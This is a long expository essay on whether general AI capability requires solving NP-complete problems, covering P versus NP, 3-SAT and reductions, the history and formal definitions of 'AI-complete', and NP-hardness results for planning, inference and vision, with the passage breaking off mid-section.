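# Whether General AI Capability Requires Solving NP-Complete Problems

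## What are NP-complete and AI-complete problems?

NP-complete problems are search problems in which a proposed answer is easy to check, but nobody knows a fast method that finds one in every case. General forms of timetabling, packing, route planning and Sudoku are NP-complete. Since the early 1970s, computer scientists have treated these problems as the standard example of a precisely defined kind of difficulty. "AI-complete" is a looser term that AI researchers modelled on "NP-complete" in the 1980s. They apply it to tasks, such as understanding ordinary language, that seem to need general intelligence, meaning competence across roughly the whole range of intellectual work that people do.

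The similarity of the names suggests that the two kinds of difficulty are linked. If general intelligence means being able to do hard things, and NP-complete problems are the standard examples of hard things, then perhaps a generally capable AI must be able to solve them. Whether that follows depends mostly on the meaning of "solve", which complexity theorists, puzzle enthusiasts and delivery companies use in three different ways. Distinguishing these meanings requires a little theory.

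### P, NP and reductions

Complexity theorists distinguish a problem from an instance. An instance is one case, such as one logical formula or one map of cities. A problem is a question together with the infinite collection of instances it applies to. They study how the number of steps an algorithm needs grows as the instances get larger.

P is the class of yes/no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps never exceeds some polynomial in the input size n, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of yes/no problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed "yes" solution in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same. It remains open, though most theorists believe they differ.

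The usual example of a problem in NP is 3-SAT. The input is a set of clauses, each containing three true/false conditions, and the task is to decide whether some assignment of the variables satisfies every clause. Here is a small instance with four variables and six clauses.

1. A or B or C
2. not A or B or D
3. not A or not B or C
4. not A or not C or not D
5. A or not B or D
6. not B or not C or D

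We can start by setting A to true, which satisfies clauses 1 and 5. If B is also true, clause 3 forces C to be true, clause 4 forces D to be false, and clause 6 fails. So B has to be false. Clause 2 then forces D to be true, and clause 4 forces C to be false. The candidate solution is therefore A and D true, B and C false. We can check it clause by clause. A being true satisfies clauses 1 and 5, D being true satisfies 2 and 6, B being false satisfies 3, and C being false satisfies 4.

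Checking the assignment required looking at each clause once, while finding it involved a wrong guess and backtracking. With four variables the difference hardly matters, since there are only 16 possible assignments (five of which work). But each additional variable doubles the number. Twenty variables give 1,048,576 assignments, and 300 give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A computer that tested a billion assignments a second would take about a thousandth of a second for 20 variables and about 6 × 10⁷³ years for 300. An algorithm that needed n³ steps would need 27 million at n = 300, which would take about 0.03 seconds at a billion steps a second.

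A reduction is a polynomial-time translation of one problem into another, so that solving the second solves the first. For example, the problem of colouring a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match can be reduced to 3-SAT. Each country gets three variables, one per colour, and a clause requiring it to be red, green or blue. For each border and each colour, another clause forbids the two neighbours from both having that colour. This clause has only two conditions, so one is repeated to make three. A map with 10 countries and 20 borders becomes a formula with 30 variables and 70 clauses, and any assignment that satisfies the formula gives a colouring of the map. If the assignment makes a country both red and green, either colour will do. A fast method for 3-SAT would therefore also colour maps quickly, and in that sense 3-SAT is at least as hard as map colouring.

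A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every problem in NP can be reduced to it in polynomial time. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that satisfiability is NP-complete, and Richard Karp's 1972 paper extended the result to 21 problems. Researchers now know of thousands. A polynomial-time algorithm for any of them would yield one for every problem in NP, but nobody has found such an algorithm.

The wider term NP-hard covers any problem at least as hard as every problem in NP, whether or not it is in NP itself. In the travelling salesman problem, the question "Is there a tour of these cities shorter than 1,000 kilometres?" is NP-complete and not just NP-hard, because anyone can check a proposed tour by adding up its length. "Find the shortest tour" is NP-hard but not NP-complete, because it is not a yes/no question, and a tour alone does not prove that no shorter one exists. Most practical problems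 of this kind ask for the best solution, as the second version does.

### Single puzzles, typical puzzles and near-best answers

NP-completeness is a property of problems with infinitely many instances. No finite set of puzzles is NP-complete, however hard the puzzles are, because a program could store every answer in a table and look it up. Sudoku on the usual nine-by-nine grid is therefore not NP-complete, but its generalisation to grids of every size is. Theorems about NP-completeness concern how running time grows with the size of the instance, and a score on a finite test is at most indirect evidence of that growth. Solving a hundred difficult formulas does not show that a program can solve 3-SAT efficiently at every size, nor does failing on them show that NP-completeness is the cause.

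NP-completeness results also concern the worst instances of each size, which may be rare. Some restricted kinds of formula are easy in every case. Cook and Mitchell (1997) note that three is the smallest clause length at which satisfiability is NP-complete. With two conditions per clause, an algorithm can decide whether any formula can be satisfied in time proportional to the formula's length. The same holds for clauses of any length that contain at most one variable without a "not". Formulas used to verify chip designs often have a helpful structure too, and solvers (specialised programs for such problems) regularly handle formulas with far more than 300 variables.

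Even formulas with no structure are mostly easy to solve. In *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems*, Mitchell, Selman and Levesque (1992) generated random 3-SAT formulas with different ratios of clauses to variables. They ran a search procedure that, much like the hand solution above, sets a variable, follows the forced consequences, and backs up at a contradiction. The procedure finished quickly at low ratios and fairly quickly at high ratios, but the work peaked sharply at about 4.3 clauses per variable. Later estimates put the critical ratio near 4.27.

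A formula with few clauses has many solutions, so most guesses turn out well. With very many clauses, contradictions appear after a few guesses, so the search can stop early. Near the critical ratio of clauses to variables, about half of all random formulas have a solution, and a wrong guess may not lead to a contradiction until much later in the search.

In this middle region, the average number of solutions is no guide to whether a particular formula has one. A random clause of three conditions is true under seven-eighths of all assignments, so a random formula with n variables and m clauses has on average 2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ solutions. For 300 variables and 1,281 clauses, a ratio of 4.27, the average is about 10¹⁶. Yet roughly half of these formulas have no solution. A minority with enormous numbers of solutions pull the average up.

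The ratio predicts how hard a formula will typically be, but it gives no guarantee for a particular formula. *On the Complexity of Unsatisfiability Proofs for Random k-CNF* describes the experimental difficulty curves as very low below the threshold, with a precipitous rise at it and a quick decline above. But Gent and Walsh (1994), who placed the transition at about 4.25, also found regions where formulas are usually easy and occasionally extraordinarily hard. These results bear on what Mitchell and colleagues report as a "fundamental disagreement" in AI over what NP-hardness implies, with one camp holding that designers of AI systems would have to give something up to get acceptable behaviour. The experiments suggest that whether they would have to depends heavily on which instances a system will meet.

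Designers can settle for less than the best answer, and they often lose little by doing so. An example is the shortest-tour problem on a map where going direct is never longer than going via a third city. Finding the shortest network of roads that connects all the cities is in P. That network is no longer than the shortest tour, because removing one leg from a tour leaves a network that still connects all the cities. Walking around the network using each road twice, and skipping cities already visited, therefore gives a tour at most twice as long as the best one. This takes polynomial time and doesn't require finding the best tour. More careful methods have better guarantees, and in practice they usually come within a few per cent of the best tour.

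This does not work everywhere. For 3-SAT, a nearly right answer is one that satisfies most of the clauses, and flipping a coin for each variable satisfies seven-eighths of them on average. Johan Håstad proved in the 1990s that guaranteeing any fixed improvement on seven-eighths is NP-hard, even for formulas whose clauses can all be satisfied. When a problem requires an exact yes or no, such as whether a circuit can ever reach a forbidden state, an assignment that satisfies 99 per cent of the clauses may be useless.

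### Where "AI-complete" came from

An early written use of the term "AI-complete" is in Erik Mueller's doctoral thesis, *Daydreaming and Computation*, finished at the University of California, Los Angeles, in March 1987. Mueller, who had written a program that simulates daydreaming, called daydreaming "but one more AI-complete problem", meaning that whoever solved any one problem of artificial intelligence could solve all the others.

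Fanya Montalvo is usually credited with coining the term "AI-complete". The credit rests on a footnote in Mallery's *Thinking About Foreign Policy* (1988), an MIT study of computer models of international relations. This is thin evidence, but Mallery was in a good position to know, since the acknowledgments list Montalvo among the people whose conversations informed the study. Mallery explains the term by analogy to NP-completeness. An AI-complete problem is as difficult as the central problem of AI, "making computers as intelligent as people", and Mallery's example is understanding natural-language text.

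The word passed from the laboratories into the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang. Its *AI-complete* entry marks the term as usage from MIT and Stanford and defines it by the same analogy, as a problem whose solution presupposes building human-level intelligence. The entry adds that such a problem is, "in other words, just too hard". Its examples are building a system that sees as well as a human and one that understands and speaks a language as well as a human. The wording hardly changed between 1991 and 2003, except that the editors kept updating the year in the remark that all attempts so far had failed. Usage today is much the same. LessWrong's *AI-complete* page notes that people mostly use the term to describe a problem's difficulty qualitatively.

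Shapiro's encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, published in the early 1990s and later revised, gives the most systematic early list of AI-complete areas. Shapiro calls an area AI-complete if solving its problem is equivalent to producing a generally intelligent program. The revised article applies the label to natural language, problem solving and search, knowledge representation and reasoning, learning, vision, and robotics, with a short argument for each. Shapiro argues that understanding language takes encyclopedic knowledge, so a complete language system would be a complete intelligent system, and that the ultimate learning machine would learn to be generally intelligent. Vision may also require general intelligence if "interpreting" an image is defined broadly enough.

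These writers borrowed from complexity theory the idea that solving one problem solves them all, but not the formal methods that make the idea exact. Karp could prove that an efficient algorithm for any of his 21 problems would give efficient algorithms for the rest, because each problem has a precise definition and each translation between problems has a known limit on its running time. Shapiro's areas have neither, and the arguments that connect them are informal. Later attempts to supply the missing definitions include Yampolskiy's *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*. The two families are also nearly opposites in how easily a solution can be checked. A solution to an NP-complete problem is by definition easy to check, whereas Shapiro remarks that nobody has well-defined criteria for whether a person understands a language, and so nobody can have them for a program.

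No one claimed that the tasks were combinatorial, either. The Jargon File attributes the failures in vision and language to the amount of context and "intelligence" that the tasks seem to require, rather than to the number of combinations to try. Mallery's study is good evidence here because it uses both terms and keeps them separate. Mallery calls language understanding AI-complete, and mentions NP-completeness separately when discussing a 1985 result by David Chapman on planning for several goals at once. (Mallery mistakenly writes there of NP-complete "algorithms"; completeness is a property of problems.) Mallery never infers one kind of difficulty from the other.

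The two ideas come closest in Shapiro's entry for problem solving and search, which describes the area as treating problems as spaces of potential solutions, in which a program must find "the true one or the best one". That description fits 3-SAT and the travelling salesman problem. But the argument for calling the area AI-complete is only that any task AI researchers study may be seen as a problem to be solved. A task that can be described as a search is not necessarily hard. Sorting a list of names is also a search, through every possible order of the names, and any spreadsheet does it in an instant.

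### Three meanings of "solve"

If the shared suffix settles nothing, one has to ask directly whether a generally capable AI must be able to solve NP-complete problems.

In complexity theory, "solving" a problem means worst-case solving, which is being correct and fast on every instance of every size. Shapiro's definition of an algorithm requires only that it terminate with the correct answer on every instance, so trying every assignment for a 3-SAT formula qualifies, even though it is far too slow at 300 variables. If general AI required worst-case solving, with "fast" meaning polynomial time on an ordinary computer, it could exist only if P equals NP, so the question in this sense is about mathematical possibility. No human is known to meet this requirement either, so anyone who thinks general AI must meet it has to explain why people count as intelligent.

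Limited exact solving, which is much more familiar, means finding correct answers on instances of bounded size or special structure, as a person does with a newspaper Sudoku or the formula above, and as a solver does with a chip design. It usually stops working at some point. Shapiro observes that search programs in practice run until they reach a preset limit on time or memory, and can then report only that they found nothing, although a little more work might have produced an answer. Whether general AI requires limited exact solving depends on the size and kind of instances, and on whether the system may use pencil and paper or a solver. Experiments can show what people and machines manage under each condition. Deciding how much a general AI must solve is then partly a decision about what "general" should mean, and has little to do with P versus NP.

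A dispatcher planning the day's deliveries wants a good-enough solution, meaning a valid answer of acceptable quality without a guarantee that it is the best. Shapiro quotes Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, who made it a principle of "soft computing" to "exploit the tolerance for imprecision" in return for tractability and low cost. Mallery draws a similar lesson from Chapman's result. If planning is intractable, decision-makers will probably "satisfice", Herbert Simon's word for taking an option that meets one's standard and then ending the search. In this sense of solving, the question is whether ordinary competent behaviour involves problems that are NP-hard in their general form, and whether rough answers to them are enough. The answer could be yes even if P and NP are different, and it would not require a machine to do anything that people do not already do.

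The meaning of "solve" can easily shift in the middle of an argument. For example, someone might argue that because planning is NP-hard and a general AI must be able to plan, a general AI must be able to solve an NP-hard problem. The first premise is about worst-case solving. The second is plausible only for good-enough solving, since nobody expects a competent planner to find the best plan for every conceivable situation. The premises therefore support only the need for decent plans, though the conclusion sounds as if general AI would require something close to a proof that P equals NP.

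## Do formal definitions of AI-completeness include NP-complete problems?

An exact definition of "AI-complete" ought to settle whether general intelligence includes solving 3-SAT. Several groups of computer scientists proposed definitions between 2003 and 2013. In 2012, Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, proposed the one modeled most closely on NP-completeness. It keeps reductions but replaces the requirement that solutions be easy to check with the requirement that people can solve the problem.

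### Yampolskiy's definitions

Yampolskiy starts from a human oracle, an idealised black box that takes a string of symbols and returns the answer people would give. One version, HumanBest, has every cognitive ability that any human being has, so it plays chess like a world champion and translates like the best translator. The other, HumanAverage, returns the average decision of all human minds, as the number of minds goes to infinity. Where an average makes no sense, Yampolskiy would accept another way of combining people's answers. An AI problem is any problem that a human oracle can solve, and three more definitions build on this one.

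- A problem is AI-complete if it is an AI problem and a polynomial-time algorithm can convert every AI problem into it.
- A problem is AI-hard if some AI-complete problem reduces to it in polynomial time, whether or not people can solve it.
- A problem is AI-easy if an ordinary computer could solve it in polynomial time with the help of an oracle for some AI problem.

AI-easy contains every problem in P, because a computer can solve those problems without using the oracle. For example, multiplying two numbers of a million digits each is AI-easy, though nobody could do it by hand. *Turing Test as a Defining Feature of AI-Completeness* (Yampolskiy, 2013) presents a later version of the theory and adds a class of "C-complete" problems, which concern reproducing the mind's internal states.

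Yampolskiy needed a first AI-complete problem, just as Karp needed Cook's theorem as a starting point for his reductions. He chose the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden candidate and tries to tell whether it is human. His proof that the test is AI-complete has two steps.

1. The Turing test is an AI problem. Passing it takes human-like performance, and a human oracle by definition performs like a human.
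2. Every AI problem reduces to the Turing test. Any such problem has an input string, which encodes the question, and an output string, which encodes the solution. Let the judge ask the input as a question and expect the output as the reply. Copying a string takes very little time, so the conversion is polynomial.

Other problems can then also count as AI-complete if a system that solves them could be used to pass the Turing test. A system that answered questions as well as a person could pass if each of the judge's remarks were given to it as a question, provided that questions may refer back to earlier ones. A system that understood speech could also pass if text-to-speech software converted the judge's remarks to audio.

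Chess does not qualify as AI-complete under Yampolskiy's rule of thumb, which is to ask whether an instance of the problem could encode any question a judge might ask. A starting position on a standard board holds too little information. Each of the 64 squares is either empty or holds one of 12 kinds of piece, which gives at most 13⁶⁴ arrangements, enough to encode about 30 characters of ordinary computer text. This argument depends on the size of the board, not the difficulty of the game, so it would not exclude 3-SAT, whose formulas can be any length.

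Programming comes out as AI-hard but not AI-complete. A perfect programmer could pass the Turing test by treating each remark as an assignment to write a program that replies to it as an average person would. But Yampolskiy argues that programming is not itself an AI problem, because human oracles cannot complete every assignment. The example is "Write a program to pass Turing Test", which people were not known to be able to do. (Strictly, this shows only that programming was not known to be AI-complete.)

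### Is 3-SAT an AI problem?

If unrestricted 3-SAT, with formulas of every size, were an AI problem, it would reduce to every AI-complete problem. Every problem in NP reduces to 3-SAT, and two polynomial-time reductions in a row still take polynomial time, so every AI-complete problem, including the Turing test, would be NP-hard. A polynomial-time program that never failed a Turing test would then prove that P equals NP.

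This argument requires 3-SAT to be an AI problem, which depends on whether people can "solve" it. One can examine this by giving formulas to a candidate in a Turing test.

A formula with five Boolean variables and 21 clauses has 32 possible assignments. In a few minutes, a person with a pencil can find one that satisfies the formula or establish that none does. The human answer is correct, apart from occasional mistakes.

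A 500-variable formula near the critical ratio has about 2,135 clauses and 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ possible assignments. Reading the clauses at five seconds each takes about three hours, so a person asked for a solution would refuse, guess or make a joke. Turing's 1950 sample dialogue allows for such answers. The witness declines to write a sonnet, then takes 30 seconds to add two five-digit numbers and gets the sum wrong. A candidate that returned a correct assignment for 500 variables within a second would not pass as human.

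Two different problems take a formula as input. Saying what a person would reply to the formula is an AI problem by definition. Deciding whether the formula has a solution is an AI problem only if people can do it correctly. A person's reply will be correct for a formula with five variables, but usually not for one with 500. Yampolskiy's proof shows that the Turing test is at least as hard as the problems people can solve, but it gives no reason to think that the test includes problems they can't.

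The number of variables does not exactly determine which formulas people can solve. If every clause of a 500-variable formula contains a variable without a "not", a person who notices this can satisfy the formula by making every variable true. But Yampolskiy's treatment of programming suggests that a problem is excluded if people fail on some of its instances, which would exclude unrestricted 3-SAT. A version restricted to, for example, ten variables would still be included, but like nine-by-nine Sudoku it is finite, and so not NP-complete. Although people can solve some instances exactly, the argument for NP-hardness requires that they solve the worst cases too.

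HumanBest leads to the same conclusion if "the union of all human minds" means that the oracle's answers must come from a method that somebody actually has. If the oracle could instead pick whichever person happened to be right about each formula, it could decide 3-SAT perfectly with only two people, one who always says yes and one who always says no. But choosing between them would be as hard as deciding the formula itself.

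### Changing what the oracle may do

Shahaf and Amir (2007), in *Towards a theory of AI completeness*, had already allowed the oracle's powers to vary. Their human-assisted Turing machine is an ordinary computer that can consult a person as its oracle. In the simplest version, the person decides certain problems in constant time, regardless of input length. Other versions give the person a running time that depends on input length, a probability of answering correctly, or a reward that affects performance.

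The model measures how much work the human and the machine each do under a given method of solving a problem. *AI-Completeness* (Šekrst, 2020) reports some of these pairs of measures. Reading printed or handwritten text probably takes constant human work and polynomial machine work. For a Turing test of n sentences, both amounts are proportional to n if the person remembers the conversation. If the machine has to resend the whole history at every turn, its work grows with n², since ten sentences require 1 + 2 + ... + 10 = 55 transmissions. If the person also has to reread the history each time, the human work grows with n² as well. *Toward complexity measures for systems involving human computation* (Crouser, Hescott and Chang, 2014) used a related model to compare existing systems that combine people and computers.

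This measure shows how much work the person and the machine each do, but the theorist has to assume which problems the person can decide. If the theorist assumes that a person can decide 3-SAT at a glance, then 3-SAT requires little work from either. The model provides no way to test that assumption, so the result depends on which abilities the theorist grants the person.

With a computer, a person can solve much larger formulas. A good solver can usually settle a random formula with 500 variables, even near the critical ratio, although it may take hours. It will still fail on formulas that are large enough. Yampolskiy, however, rules out this kind of help. The computer may convert input and output, for instance by playing a string of bits as a video, but further assistance would make the oracle "Computer Complete" as well. This restriction is sensible but hard to apply. A display that highlights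 every forced value in a formula is arguably just a display, yet it does a good part of the search.

With unlimited time and paper, a person can carry out any algorithm, so 3-SAT does count as an AI problem, and every AI-complete problem is therefore NP-hard. Yampolskiy (2021), however, in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, proposes 120 years as a generous limit on what a person could learn to do. Someone who tests one assignment a minute without sleeping needs two years for 20 variables and about 128 years for 26. Under that limit, exhaustive search fails at 26 variables, though the backtracking method would get further.

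But without a time limit, no problem is AI-complete, because the AI problems would include everything that an algorithm can decide, however slowly. Whichever problem is picked as the hardest, others would take so much longer to solve that they couldn't be reduced to it in polynomial time. The same difficulty came up in a 2007 exchange on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics. McCarthy (2007), in *AI-completeness*, remarked that nobody had proved anything to be AI-complete, and proposed as a candidate the problem of deciding whether a sentence of first-order logic, the logic of "for all" and "there exists", is valid. No algorithm can do this in every case. Shipman (2007), in *AI-completeness*, replied that the problem looked AI-hard, but would be AI-complete only if people could compute things that no computer can.

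An oracle may instead answer correctly only with some probability p. Guessing gets a yes/no question right half the time, so p has to exceed one half by some margin for the answers to be useful. If the errors are also independent, taking the majority of enough answers can make the result as reliable as needed. With p at 0.6, the majority of 101 answers is right about 98 per cent of the time. An oracle with such a margin on every formula would solve 3-SAT for most purposes, but there is no reason to think that people have that margin on large formulas near the critical ratio.

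A high average score can also be misleading. In a batch of large random formulas whose clause-to-variable ratios are mostly well away from 4.27, a person could answer "yes" below that ratio and "no" above it and nearly always be right without solving a single formula. Requiring a satisfying assignment prevents this for "yes" answers, since anyone can check the assignment, but not for "no" answers.

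### A definition tied to current programs

In 2003, von Ahn, Blum and colleagues wanted tests that would let people into a website and keep automated programs out, such as typing the letters of a distorted word. Their paper, *CAPTCHA*, defines an AI problem as a set of instances, a probability distribution over them, and a function that gives the right answers. Some fraction of people must be able to answer correctly with a probability above a chosen threshold. The problem is hard if no current program reaches a chosen success rate within a chosen time, and the AI community agrees that such a program is hard to find.

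Applying this definition to 3-SAT requires specifying which formulas are included. Formulas with five variables form an AI problem, but not a hard one, because any programmer can write a program that solves them. Random formulas with 500 variables are not hard in this sense either, because existing solvers can handle them. It is unclear whether they are an AI problem at all. Von Ahn and colleagues set no limit on how long people may take, "even if we have to assume they will live hundreds of years", but hundreds of years might not be enough to solve formulas of this size.

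The definition does not classify unrestricted 3-SAT, because it gives programs a fixed time limit, whereas NP-completeness concerns how running time grows with input size. Von Ahn and colleagues write that their AI problems "do not deal with asymptotics". If codebreakers learn to factor 1,024-bit numbers, users of encryption can move to 2,048 bits, but distorted words have no comparable size to increase. Test designers can instead repeat the test. If a program passes one time in ten, requiring two passes in a row cuts its chances to one in a hundred.

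A problem that is hard in this sense can stop being hard. Von Ahn and colleagues noted that many AI researchers expected every hard AI problem to be solved eventually, and Šekrst cites a 2018 program that read the distorted text of several websites with 100 per cent accuracy in about a twentieth of a second. 3-SAT, by contrast, would remain NP-complete even if someone proved that P equals NP.

Demasi, Szwarcfiter and Cruz (2010), in *A Theoretical Framework to Formalize AGI-Hard Problems*, sort problems by whether they require human-level intelligence. They call problems that do "AGI-Bound" and problems at least as hard as all of those "AGI-Hard", and they consider the rest of no interest to researchers on general AI. 3-SAT probably belongs in the last group, because a short backtracking program with no general intelligence can solve the formulas that people can solve, along with many that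 they cannot.

### Weaknesses of the framework

The reduction to the Turing test is correct but adds little information. It works because a judge may ask anything, including every question that people can answer. Shipman called Turing's imitation game "practically the definition of AI-complete". Karp's reductions were informative because they connected problems that looked unrelated, such as map colouring and logic, whereas the reduction to the Turing test only copies a question into a chat window.

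Polynomial-time conversion is also too powerful for this purpose. Suppose an efficient human-level AI existed, meaning a polynomial-time program that gives the same answers as the human oracle. The conversion algorithm could run this program to solve any yes/no AI problem itself, then output a won position in noughts and crosses for "yes" and a lost one for "no". This would make noughts and crosses AI-complete. Yampolskiy allows for the possibility that all AI problems turn out to be AI-complete, and efficient human-level AI would more or less make that true. It would also put every AI problem in P. Then, if P and NP are different, 3-SAT could not be an AI problem, and no AI-complete problem could be NP-hard.

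Chow (2007), in *AI-completeness*, suggested a looser definition that avoids this trouble. A problem is AI-complete if the methods used to build a solver for it would also work for building a solver for any other problem requiring intelligence. This separates AI-completeness from computational complexity. Chess and Go, Chow noted, seem to belong to a higher complexity class than finding proofs of limited length, which is in NP. Chow nevertheless thought original mathematics a defensible candidate for AI-completeness, and conjectured that no two-player strategy game people can reasonably play would qualify. Within ten years, programs beat the best Go players without being generally intelligent. The definition's drawback is that nobody can prove a problem meets it, because whether methods carry over is an engineering judgement.

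No version of the framework defines exactly which problems humans can solve. Chow observed that people play Go or translate a text in hours, but may need years and a large community to do well at problems like McCarthy's, so which problems qualify depends on the time allowed. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) defines general AI relative to a family of tasks, a distribution over them, a measure of performance and a budget of resources. Under this definition, whether general AI includes solving 3-SAT depends on which formulas one includes and how much time one allows.

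Generality can also be defined without reference to human ability. Yampolskiy argued in 2021 that people are not general intelligences, because a general agent could learn anything that any other agent can learn. A machine that is general in this sense would have to match today's solvers, including on 500-variable formulas. This is much more demanding than passing a Turing test, but it still requires exact solutions for only a limited set of instances.

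### Šekrst's case for good-enough answers

Šekrst argues that strong AI, a machine with a human-like capacity to understand or learn any intellectual task, does not need exact solutions to NP-complete problems. People find satisfactory answers to such problems when they are of a reasonable size, as experiments on the travelling salesman problem indicate. Šekrst suggests that it would be odd to treat human capacities as the epitome of intelligence and then require AI to exceed them.

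The argument's other example is training neural networks, which it treats as the problem of deciding whether any setting of a network's weights produces the right outputs for a given set of training examples. Stephen Judd showed in 1988 that this problem is NP-hard in general, and Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest later proved that a version of it is NP-complete even for a network of three nodes. Engineers still train much larger networks using gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and they accept a result that is good enough. They also make networks larger than necessary, which seems to make training easier.

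This argument is persuasive for good-enough solving, but lowering the standard does not by itself remove the worst-case difficulty, because Judd's result holds even if the network has to get only two-thirds of the examples right. Training must also succeed partly because the cases engineers meet are easier than the worst ones. Šekrst does not separate the effect of the lower standard from that of the easier cases, and concludes that computational complexity is apparently the only limiting factor for general AI, which fits poorly with the rest of the argument.

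Some problems, such as verifying a chip design, need an exact answer. But an engineer without a computer could not give one for a large circuit, so these problems do not contradict the claim that human-level AI can do without exact solutions.

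## Are the everyday tasks of an intelligent agent NP-hard?

Everyone has to plan, recognise objects, explain what they observe and understand sentences. Between 1987 and 1994, computer scientists proved that standard formal models of all these tasks are NP-hard or harder. If the models are accurate, ordinary thinking involves NP-hard problems, and a general AI cannot avoid them.

The NP-hardness proofs concern the worst case, but in everyday life people solve only some instances exactly and find good-enough answers to others. How relevant the proofs are to intelligence therefore depends on which instances come up and how exact the answers have to be.

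### Meetings, suitcases and seating plans

The informal case is that daily life is full of NP-hard problems. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI*, lists scheduling meetings, seating wedding guests, timetabling exams, packing a suitcase and planning a round of errands. Planning errands is the travelling salesman problem, and packing is the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Exam timetabling is map colouring in which the exams are countries, the time slots are colours, and two exams share a border if any student takes both. The post concludes that human reasoning is fundamentally the ability to solve such problems, because easy ones do not require people to sit and think.

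Several of these tasks are easier than they look. Finding a time when 12 people are free takes at most 480 checks in a week with 40 slots, and scheduling becomes hard only when many meetings compete for the same people. Eight errands can be ordered in 40,320 ways, and a computer can try them all in well under a second.

A traveller choosing from 40 items has about 10¹² possible ways to pack a suitcase, but a program can avoid checking them all when the weights are small whole numbers. It takes the items one at a time and records in a table the best value it can reach so far for every total weight up to the limit. With a limit of 23 kilograms and weights in whole grams, the table has 40 × 23,000, or 920,000, entries, so a computer can easily solve a problem of this size exactly.

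Seating wedding guests is a better example. There are about 6 × 10⁸⁵ ways to divide 100 guests among ten tables of ten, and nobody knows a comparable shortcut for seating as many friends together as possible. But the couple want an evening without quarrels, so they stop when they have a plan that is good enough.

One commenter on the post made a similar point about packing. The commenter argued that a language model need not work through the knapsack problem in words, because it can recognise the type of problem and call a solver, and the answer only has to be good enough. People avoid the hard problem by making executive decisions, such as leaving something behind or buying more luggage. The author replied that these tasks mix heavy computation with subjective judgement, and that it can be difficult to write down everything that matters. The commenter answered that specifying a problem is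 hard but not NP-hard, since people do it all the time. People also plan errands all the time, so this reason is weak. A better reason is that "specify what matters" has no exact definition, so complexity theory does not apply to it.

Defining reasoning as the ability to solve NP-hard problems also fails, because multiplying two ten-digit numbers by hand takes sustained thought, yet multiplication is in P. The post also wrongly equates NP-hardness with exponential running time. NP-hardness implies only that the time grows faster than any polynomial, if P and NP differ. For planning the shortest route for errands on a flat map with straight-line distances, algorithms that are slower than polynomial but faster than exponential have existed for decades.

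### Planning

The formal results are harder to dismiss because they concern abilities an agent uses constantly, such as planning. Much of the work on planning uses STRIPS, a language that researchers developed around 1970 for a mobile robot. A STRIPS model describes the world as a list of true/false conditions, such as "block A is on block B". Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which make some conditions true and others false. The task is to find a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goals. A model of three blocks on a table needs 12 conditions and 18 actions, and a model of ten blocks needs 110 conditions and 900 actions.

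Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains NP, and most theorists believe it is larger. Planning can be harder than 3-SAT because plans can be extremely long. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 30 discs takes more than a billion moves, so nobody could check the plan in time polynomial in the puzzle's size. Bylander's result holds even if each action has at most two preconditions and two effects, the agent knows the whole starting state and no action ever fails.

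If actions can make conditions true but never false, a plan needs no more steps than there are conditions, and the problem becomes NP-complete. In Bylander's reduction from 3-SAT, each variable has one action that sets it to true and another that sets it to false, and taking either blocks the other. Further actions mark a clause as satisfied once the agent has chosen a value that satisfies it. The goal is to mark every clause. The formula with four variables and six clauses solved by hand above becomes a planning problem with 14 conditions and 26 actions. Its solution becomes a plan of ten steps, four to set the variables and six to mark the clauses.

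Bylander also found easy cases. Planning in a slightly modified blocks world is in P, because the agent can put every block on the table and then build the goal stacks from the bottom up. But finding the shortest plan is NP-hard. If the agent leaves a block alone when it and everything beneath it are already in their final places, this method moves each of the other blocks at most twice. Any plan has to move each of those blocks at least once, so an agent stacking blocks can find a good enough plan, at most twice as long as the shortest, without solving the NP-hard problem.

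### Inference and explanation

STRIPS models an agent that knows the facts. The standard model for an agent that doesn't is a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes' values. Inference means computing the probability of something unobserved, such as a disease, from observations such as test results.

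Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference is NP-hard. Course notes from the University of Illinois explain the idea by converting a formula into a network. Each variable becomes a node that is true with probability one half. Each clause becomes a node that is true exactly when at least one of its conditions holds, and further nodes join the clauses with "and". The probability that the last node is true equals the share of assignments that satisfy the formula. For the six-clause formula it is 5/16, and for a formula with no solution it is zero. Anyone who could compute these probabilities quickly could decide 3-SAT and even count the solutions.

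The proof assumes that the network may have any shape. If the arrows form a simple tree, inference takes polynomial time.

A doctor may want the most probable explanation of all the findings, rather than the probability of one disease. Shimony (1994), in *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard*, showed that finding this explanation is NP-hard too, even for various restricted network shapes. Philosophers call reasoning to the best explanation abduction. Bylander and three colleagues analysed it without probabilities in 1991. In their model, each hypothesis accounts for certain findings, and an explanation is a set of hypotheses that together account for all the findings.

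Finding some explanation is easy if the hypotheses do not interact, but NP-complete if some hypotheses exclude others. One can encode a formula by treating each clause as a finding, and "A is true" and "A is false" as rival hypotheses that account for the clauses they satisfy. Finding the most plausible explanation is NP-hard even without rival hypotheses.

### Vision and language

In the late 1980s John Tsotsos studied visual search, such as looking for a red circle among green ones. This requires deciding whether a noisy image matches a target. Van Rooij (2003), in *Tractable Cognition*, describes a simplified version in which every pixel gets two scores, one for how much its brightness differs from the target's and one for how strongly the two correlate. A system that compares whole images only has to add up the scores. In what Tsotsos called the bottom-up version, the system must determine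 whether any set of pixels, however scattered, has a low enough total difference and a high enough total correlation. Tsotsos proved this version NP-hard. It closely resembles the knapsack problem, with difference as weight and correlation as value.

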